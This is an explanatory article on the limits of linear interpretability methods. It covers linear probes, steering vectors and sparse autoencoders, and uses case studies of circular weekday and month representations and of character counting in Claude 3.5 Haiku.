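# Nonlinear and multidimensional representations and the limits of linear interpretability methods

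## Linear representations and the methods that look for them

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Each point in this space is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while processing an input. Most everyday tools in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how, search for such directions, and they work well when a concept has one. If the network stores a concept in some other shape, these tools can give a false negative, returning a poor score or nothing at all, just as they would if the network lacked the concept.

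### Reading and changing activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. These numbers are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a shared running vector called the residual stream and adds its own result back in. The model's state at one token and one layer is a point in activation space, with the activations as its coordinates, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

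The oldest evidence that such directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so king − man + woman is close to queen. But this pattern doesn't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

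A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. To build one for "is this text French?", a researcher collects activations h from French and English texts, fits weights w and an offset b, and uses w·h + b as the score. The probe classifies a text as French if its score is above a threshold. This threshold defines a flat boundary in activation space, so the probe is accurate only if the French texts lie mostly on one side and the English texts mostly on the other. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can learn a curved boundary.

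Probes only read activations, so they may succeed on information that the network never uses. For this reason, researchers also run interventions, in which they change activations and observe the effect on the output. Steering is an intervention that pushes activations along a chosen direction or path. Researchers commonly take the average activation over texts that show a concept, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model runs.

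Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to know in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients x at zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which texts activate each direction. In Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, one direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its coefficient steered the model's answers toward the bridge.

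A concept's probe and its steering vector need not estimate the same direction. Suppose a layer represents "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), so that a text with both has the activation (2, 1). Adding "cat" to an activation means adding (1, 0), but reading "cat" while ignoring "happy" requires the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the same picture to separate two claims that are usually made together. Linear representation means that activations are a sum of feature vectors, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates can recover each feature. Garg et al. prove that the first does not guarantee the second when a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*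 (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for cases where only a nonlinear decoder can recover the features.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish steering vectors from probe weights. Measuring one coordinate of activation space in units a tenth the size makes every steering vector's component along that coordinate ten times larger and every probe weight on it ten times smaller. Because they respond in opposite ways to a change of units, they are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. The common practice of using probe weights as a steering vector therefore relies on an extra assumption about lengths and angles, which may be fine in a given case but is seldom stated.

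### What the hypothesis claims

The modern description of linear representations comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which described networks as representing "features of the input" as "directions in activation space". In its definition, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an input on which several features take the values x₁, x₂, … produces the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

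There are two reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly, as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. What the network learns about a direction also carries over to every input that contains it. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n. If a network's features are rarely active together, it can use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. This is called superposition.

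Elhage and colleagues also sketched what a nonlinear code might look like. Two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can be packed into one by rounding x down to one decimal place and adding y divided by ten. With x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, the packed number is 0.74. No weighted sum can recover y, because as the packed number rises, y drops back to zero each time the first decimal digit changes. They thought networks were unlikely to do this widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before using them, the sharp jumps would be hard to learn in training, and the packing would take extra neurons. But they described part of this argument as intuition, and listed whether models can use nonlinear representations among their open questions.

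*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that networks represent features as directions. Under the weak LRH, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while under the strong LRH, all or the vast majority are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, because many successful examples are little evidence about what the same methods missed.

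The strong form matters because a plan for safety depends on it. If every feature is a direction, one could in principle list all the directions in a model, check each for anything dangerous, and declare the model safe. Smith pointed out that this plan also assumes monosemanticity, which means that each direction represents one thing a person can understand in isolation. A counter inside an internal loop, for example, could be a direction but have no meaning in terms of the input or output. A longer list of features is also not always better. If a model stores three colours and three shapes as six features, an overlarge dictionary might list nine, one for each coloured shape, and so fail to show that the model combines colours with shapes.

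Smith's deepest objection concerns knowledge that isn't stored as a distinct item, which he called tacit representation, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a deep search through possible continuations, the reason may not be stored anywhere in the system, because the preference comes from the whole procedure. A cleverer probe would not help in such a case, whatever shape of encoding it looked for. The example shows only that tacit representation can occur in some systems. AlphaZero's search is explicit program code wrapped around a network, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example still supports his practical distinction between showing that a worrying representation exists, which direction-finding tools can do, and guaranteeing that none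 exists, which requires the strong LRH to hold for everything the model can do.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong view "wrong" outright. By then he thought the view had become much less common, and he saw SAEs as useful for exploration rather than for finding a model's true variables.

The strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis differ over how many features are linear. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) examined what it means for a single feature to be linear and found three senses in use. In the subspace sense, the differences queen − king and woman − man, and those for all similar pairs, lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes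 the concept and leaves other concepts alone, as when a steering vector switches the output from English to French without changing what it is about.

Their main result ties these together, and the core of it takes two lines. At its final layer a language model turns the context into a vector λ, holds a vector γ for each word, and gives each next word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and take the logarithm:

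log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activations, so the difference between the two word vectors is a linear probe. If all male–female pairs differ along one line, the same probe direction works for all of them, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. The intervention sense requires adding to λ a vector whose dot product is positive with the male–female difference and zero with, say, the English–French difference. This raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

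The vector used to steer a model and the vector used to probe it are still different vectors. Park and colleagues unified them with the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently, like gender and language, are perpendicular. In experiments on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, they found directions for a range of concepts and used them to build both probes and steering vectors. However, almost any two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding concepts perpendicular is weaker evidence than it looks. The proof also covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that in experiments, probes and steering mostly work best in the middle layers, for which no such theorem exists, while nonlinear representations have turned up most often at the last layer, a mismatch nobody has explained well.

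All three of these senses tie a concept to a single line, but a representation can be linear without doing so. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second, which Olah thought much deeper, is that features add and scale as vectors, so that two features present together are represented by the sum of their vectors and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Most existing methods can adapt if some features need two dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues later retitled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally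 Linear*.

A circle of weekdays can pass this broader test if each day is treated as a ray from the centre, with distance along the ray representing intensity. A probe for one day then detects the direction of that day's ray. Olah suggested that the circle should count as a single multidimensional feature, rather than seven separate features, if the space between the days is also meaningful, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

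### A working assumption

Victor Veitch, who worked on the causal inner product, described the LRH as "widely believed folk wisdom" in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* The survey by Lee and colleagues supports this description. They found two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted a selection of this literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis. Thirty-eight papers use it to justify a linear method such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector. Eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and two test it statistically.

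One of the two tests compared how well embeddings line up with attributes like gender and age against how well they line up after shuffling the attributes. The other measured whether linear decoders applied to two vision networks could predict human-labelled properties of images better than chance. Both results favoured linear structure. But a test of this kind can only reject one specific assumption about what activations would look like without linear structure, and there are few such tests because nobody knows which assumption is the right one to reject.

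Lee and colleagues make the more basic objection that the weak LRH, the version most papers seem to have in mind, can't be falsified. If a model represents weekdays as a circle, a defender can reply that weekdays weren't among the "some features" the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues propose narrower claims that can be falsified, each specifying the model, layer, feature and data in advance. A feature is then linearly represented if some weights W and offset b bring the average error of W·h + b below a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses what the probe found is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer.

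A positive finding in those 38 papers, such as a direction that steers the model, holds however the model represents other features. But when a linear method fails to find something, the model may still have learned it. For example, linear methods recover the relation between a country and its capital from a model's activations but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, although the model has learned both well.

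### Four ways a linear search can fail

A multidimensional feature is a concept that needs two or more directions together and does not split into independent parts. The standard example is the circle of weekdays. A method that looks for a single direction finds only the circle's projection onto a line, where days on opposite sides of the line overlap. The fix is small, since a linear method that uses two directions can find the plane containing the circle.

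The activations for a concept's values may also lie on a curve or another low-dimensional, usually curved shape, which interpretability researchers call a representation manifold. For example, some language models represent the numbers they add as points along a spiral. Position along a bending curve is not a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a linear probe can only fit a straight-line approximation and gets a middling score. Steering also works less well, because moving an activation in a straight line takes it off the curve, to values the network may never produce on its own. Representations that need several directions are often curved as well, as the circle is, but these are separate problems, because position around the circle is not a linear function of the coordinates even within the right plane.

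A network may also encode a concept by magnitude. In an onion representation, the network stores items along the same directions and distinguishes them by scale, so searching for a direction that separates them fails. This scheme is known from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

In the remaining case, the network's variables are linear but the researcher probes for a nonlinear combination of them. Suppose a network playing a board game has one direction for "this piece is mine" (+1) or "yours" (−1), and another for "black is to move" (+1) or "white is to move" (−1). The piece is black exactly when the product of the two is +1. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the black cases on one diagonal and the white cases on the other. No straight line separates the diagonals, and the best one classifies three of the four corners correctly.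 A nonlinear probe could read the colour, but the researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network's code is nonlinear. It is better to keep the linear probe and test for "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, as work on the board game Othello did.

Two small calculations show how such failures look in the numbers a researcher would see.

### Seven days on a circle

Put the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, Tuesday at 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees, and so on. Each day is the point (cos θ, sin θ), and there is no noise. A linear probe for the cosine or the sine is exact, since these are just the coordinates. Now ask a linear probe for the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The least-squares fit is 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ, and it gives these estimates:

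| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day's number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Linear estimate | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Position in the plane determines the day exactly, but the fit explains only about 66% of the variance. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model represents the weekday roughly and noisily. The errors are largest for Sunday and Monday because the numbering jumps from 6 back to 0 between them, although they are adjacent on the circle. Starting the week on another day moves the errors but leaves the 66% unchanged.

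A linear probe can answer some yes-or-no questions about the day but not others. To pick out Wednesday, a probe can score each point by how far it lies in Wednesday's direction. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and every other day scores below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday. The same method works for any single day. But no linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on one side of it are always consecutive, and these three aren't. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly, only one more than answering "no" every time. A nonlinear probe can separate the three days by running one detector for each and adding the results.

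The same representation therefore passes one linear test, partly passes another and fails a third. This result depends on the days lying entirely in a two-dimensional plane. If the seven points were in general position in six or more dimensions, a linear probe could separate any group of them from the rest, and real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions. In a note for Anthropic, Olah similarly warns that when a shape looks clean in its first few dimensions, the remaining ones may look like noise but still be essential to its geometry. A researcher who projects the data onto two dimensions for a plot and fits the probe there could cause the probe to fail.

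### Two rings

An example of the magnitude case is two classes of equal size in a plane. The points of one class are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those of the other around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre.

No linear score ranks points from the two rings better than chance. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For every point on either ring, the opposite point is equally likely and its score has the opposite sign. High and low scores therefore balance within each class, and the AUC is exactly 0.5 for every direction. The recipe for a steering vector also fails, because both classes have their average at the centre and the difference of the averages is the zero vector.

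On the same data, AUC shows no trace of the distinction between the rings, but accuracy shows a weak linear signal. A classifier that labels every point with a horizontal position beyond 1 as "outer" gets all the inner points right, since none lies beyond 1, and also the 39% of outer points that do. Its overall accuracy is about 70%, and no other line does better. A paper reporting either result would badly understate how separable the classes are. The squared length x² + y² is 1 on the inner ring and 9 on the outer, so a cut at 5 separates them perfectly.

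The rings also fall outside Olah's broader definition of linearity, which the weekday circle can satisfy. Under that definition, a point three times as far out along the same ray represents the same feature at three times the intensity, but in the rings that point belongs to the other class.

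## Days of the week arranged in a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that models use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Researchers have since disputed whether the positions between neighbouring days mean anything, and whether models do this calculation by moving around the circle.

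### What makes a feature irreducible

A researcher can plot any two features against each other, so a two-dimensional shape doesn't prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues distinguish the two cases by defining when a feature is reducible. A d-dimensional feature f assigns a vector of d numbers to every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is also reducible if such a split shows that the feature is a mixture, in which b is zero for some share of the inputs and those inputs form a separate group from the rest.

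Latitude and longitude are an example of independence. A place name activates both, but they are better seen as two features than as one. Dog breeds are an example of a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because a text about a beagle then uses only one of those directions. Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition. For any rotation of the axes, the horizontal position determines the vertical position up to its sign, so the two are never independent. The points are not a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of them.

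Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned each condition into a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and the minimum runs over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes a and b independent. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

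where the maximum runs over all vectors v and offsets c. In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a line, and the formula gives the share of activations that lie very close to that line compared with their typical distance from it. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The mixture index also bears on whether the circle is continuous. If the seven days were equally common and each always produced the same point, a line through any two days would capture 2/7 of the activations, about 29%, no matter how small ε was. Activations between the days would lower that share. Engels and colleagues gave this as one reason to look for such activations. They also acknowledged that their definitions are purely statistical and don't test whether the model uses the feature.

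### A search with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues expected an irreducible feature to leave a recognisable pattern in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but the SAE would need both for nearly every input, and its training penalises active directions. It does better with many directions spread around the circle, only a few of which are active at a time. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, meaning the angle between them is small.

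Engels and colleagues first grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the model's activations with all coefficients outside the group set to zero, and dropped the inputs on which no member of the group was active. They then projected the result onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and looked for shapes by eye or with the two indices.

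In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of them. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third components, because the first measured intensity, and the full shape was closer to a cone. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found days and months again, but no other clearly irreducible feature. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether they need more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering had missed them.

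Linear methods can reveal this circle, since a sparse dictionary supplied the directions and a linear projection displayed it. But someone who reads dictionary directions one at a time could miss it, because each direction covers only part of the shape. Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

### Arithmetic with days and months

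To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days to get 49 weekday prompts, and made 144 month prompts the same way. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the valid options.

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
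|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did about as well as random guessing, so a model can have the geometry without being able to do the arithmetic. The other two models failed at the same sums when the prompt stated them as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Engels and colleagues changed the network's representation of the starting day. They took the activations at the weekday's token, kept their first five principal components, and fitted a linear probe for cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. For example, if the problem is to find the day two days after Monday and the intervention replaces Monday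 with Friday, a model that relies on the circle should output Sunday. They calculated the new position from the formula for the circle instead of copying an activation from a prompt about Friday.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation at that token with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane from the SAE search worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (the score a model converts into a probability) exceeded the old answer's by an average of 2.58 with the probe's plane and 2.01 with the SAE's. The SAE's plane also carried over better to other layers. When Engels and colleagues reused both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had essentially no effect.

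These experiments show that later layers get the starting day from the circle. They don't show how those layers add the duration, because the intervention only replaces one input to the sum.

The circle for the answer was harder to find. At the final token, just before the model names a day, the leading principal components of Mistral's activations showed no circle, because the starting day and the duration interfered with it. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a separate term for every starting day and every duration, subtracted its predictions from the activations, and computed the principal components of what remained. At layer 25, this linear correction revealed a very clear circle of answers that the first projection had missed.

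Engels and colleagues also looked for positions between the days. In texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", Mistral's activations at layer 30 shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. Engels and colleagues took these shifts as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. The clusters from the SAE search also contained a few intermediate points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

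### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that interpretation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Such a curve has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday whether or not the model ever produces an activation there, so they asked whether these in-between points behave like the model's normal activations and whether any text produces them.

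Their first test relied on earlier findings that normal activations tend to sit in stable regions, where small changes have little effect on later layers, separated by much more sensitive regions. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation at the weekday's token around the ring at layer 2 in equal steps, and measured the effect on layer 28 and on the output at the end of the sentence. The effects were small near each day and large between days, with seven minima around the ring, whereas equal steps should have had roughly equal effects if the ring represented a continuous quantity. The contrast grew from layer to layer. The stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

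The strength of this pattern depends on the direction of movement and on the model. For movement along the ring, sensitivity was 3.71 times as high between the days as at the days in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral 7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. For movement in all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Part of the pattern came from the output scores of the weekday names themselves, although a weaker sevenfold pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output. This test is only suggestive on its own because, as they caution, nobody has yet established that low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations.

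Gupta and colleagues tested time of day more directly. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and compared how activations at the day's token varied with the hour and with the day. Llama did represent the time of day at this token, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane, and the main direction for the hour made an angle of 88 degrees with that plane.

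A small part of the variation fell within the plane, in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were about 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size.

To check whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions, Gupta and colleagues used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the average hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same distance along the part of the early-to-late shift that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the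 sign. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the arcs represent the hours between one day and the next.

Uncertainty about which of two days is meant seems to move activations towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a point between the two days. Gupta and colleagues varied the balance between two days in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the final full stop. As the balance became more even, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. At an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence specified one day, but no further from the nearest spoke. Averaging can hide this, because the mean of two groups on different spokes falls between them even if no single activation does. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes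 of adjacent days are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, and used a third of them to find the weekday plane. In that plane, the activations from the remaining excerpts appeared to fill much of the ring. The typical scatter for a single day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, not far below the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. But when they ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn, the preceding words moved all seven points together, leaving their arrangement mostly intact, and did not rotate days into the gaps. Once they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared.

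Every excerpt behind the web-text result ended in the name of a day, so the result couldn't have included words such as "weekend", which fell between two days in the SAE clusters from Mistral. A few words at intermediate positions would still not make a continuous scale.

Olah proposed counting the circle as one multidimensional feature if the space between the days is meaningful. In Llama, that space seems to be mostly empty, which favours treating the days as seven features that happen to share a plane. The movement toward the centre under uncertainty fits the alternative view, in which each day is a ray.

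### Smooth steering near the output

The main evidence on the other side comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28 of 32, close to the output. They grouped the activations by correct answer, averaged each group, and fitted a curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because the model gives most of the probability to the right answer and much of the rest to neighbouring days.

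Wurgaft and colleagues then steered between every pair of days, both along the fitted curve and along a straight line. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes got more probability than any single day. Geometry explains much of this, because on a perfectly even circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes the centre at a distance of only 0.22 times the radius, where no day stands out.

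The outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs by a total of 0.34 along the path when steering followed the curve of activations, and by 0.93 when it followed a straight line. The reverse experiment was to search for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. The resulting paths followed the curve of activations with an R² of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

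Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the late layer. At layer 28, the model converts activations into output scores fairly directly, so a smooth path produces a smooth change in the scores. Many layers follow layer 2, and they can amplify some differences and suppress others. To check this explanation, they repeated their measurements on Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts. Steering the weekday's token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

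The two experiments differ in depth and also in what the activations represent, which is the day in the question at the weekday's token and the answer at the final token. The seven-spoke result therefore applies mainly to the day in the question. For the answer, smooth outputs are weak evidence of continuity, since a smooth path so close to the output would produce them even if the model never used the points in between. Those points could still be meaningful, because the model's ordinary predictions split probability between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues tested uncertainty at the end of ordinary sentences, where the model had little reason to name a day next.

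None of this affects the comparison between curved and straight steering, because both paths pass through the same layer. Steering along the curve gives more natural outputs than steering along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they tested simple concepts whose values are the possible answers. It is unknown whether traits such as sycophancy have a comparable curve.

### Where the circle comes from

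A circle in activation space could exist because the model uses it to compute, moving around it like a clock hand, or it could be a by-product of which words appear near each other in the training text. The same question arises for other circular layouts, including the one for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed how text alone can produce a circle. Word embeddings are learned from how often pairs of words occur together. Suppose that, after adjusting for how common each word is, two months occur together at a rate that depends only on the time between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. In a table of these associations, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are waves, cos(2πkt/12)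 and sin(2πkt/12), where t is the month and k is a whole number. If months far apart in the year are less associated than close ones, the slowest wave, with k = 1, has the most weight. Plotting its cosine against its sine places the months in order around a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found matching shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The effect doesn't depend on months appearing together. When the researchers deleted all associations between months from the Wikipedia statistics, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months around a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information, because each occurs more often with some months than with others. The researchers could recover the order from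 a handful of highly seasonal words, but not from number words.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that the circle is present in the data before any network is trained. The paper tabulates which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus, and the principal components of the twelve month columns alone form a circle. A small autoencoder trained on the full table reproduced the circle. With more dimensions, the autoencoder instead represented the months in nearly perpendicular directions, and the circle disappeared.

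*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also reports circles in a small network trained on modular addition. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the data had no correlations for the network to reproduce. The network arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines to calculate the answer. Its accuracy was 94% when only those components were kept and 3% when only they were removed. A circle in a plot can therefore come from correlations in the data or from the network's method of calculation, and it takes an intervention to tell which.

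Training statistics can't explain all such geometry, however. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model sequences of arbitrary words generated by a random walk on a grid. Within the prompt, the activations for those words became arranged like the grid, although nothing in ordinary text would arrange them that way. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations could change the vertical position on the grid while leaving the horizontal position almost unchanged.

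*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents August on a circle of months, but it finds the answer by addition rather than by moving six places around the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues established this by copying activations between prompts. They located the part of the residual stream at layer 18 that holds the result of the sum. When they copied that part from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14 or, oddly, sometimes 114. Across both directions, the predicted sum appeared in more than 60% of cases. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond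 to September. If the model had turned around a circle of twelve months, it would have reached the same point for both numbers.

They also found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main computing block, do most of the computation for adding numbers, days, months and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons only cut it to 86%. The 28 neurons use circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. None has a period of 7 or 12, which would match the days of the week or the months.

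Feucht and colleagues also searched for a circle of answers at the final token and couldn't reliably find one before layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, which don't depend on such a search. They searched only the first five principal components, and in Mistral the leading components had obscured a circle of this kind.

The interventions by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account. They changed the starting day or month, which the model would need whether it turned around a circle or converted August to 8. Karkada and colleagues argue that models use the geometry of their representations, and the evidence supports this for the number circles. The calendar circles may have other uses. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so they did not test, for example, how many months lie between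 July and September. They also did not establish how the later layers turn 14 into February.

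## Character counts along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how the model builds this curve and uses it to decide where to end a line. A linear probe can read the count almost perfectly, but its score does not reveal the curve, which explains how the model does the task.

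### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a line breaks before the first word that would exceed it. A model trained on such text has to predict the breaks as well as the words. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the limit is 50 characters and the last line, which ends in "also called", is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to break. In a matching prompt about tin, the next word fits.

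A person can see where the margin is, but the model receives only tokens, without their character counts. Tokens range from one character to more than ten, so the number of tokens in a line doesn't give its length. The model has to add up the characters in the current line, infer the line limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

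### Building the count

The counting depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation. It then gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

Haiku's input embeddings encode each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer use these lengths to estimate how many characters the line has so far. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the preceding line break. After a few tokens, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead, and different heads switch at different points. One head switches after about four tokens. The average token has about four characters, so before the switch this head's output represents a count of about 16. After the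 switch, its output represents a higher count, adjusted up or down if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

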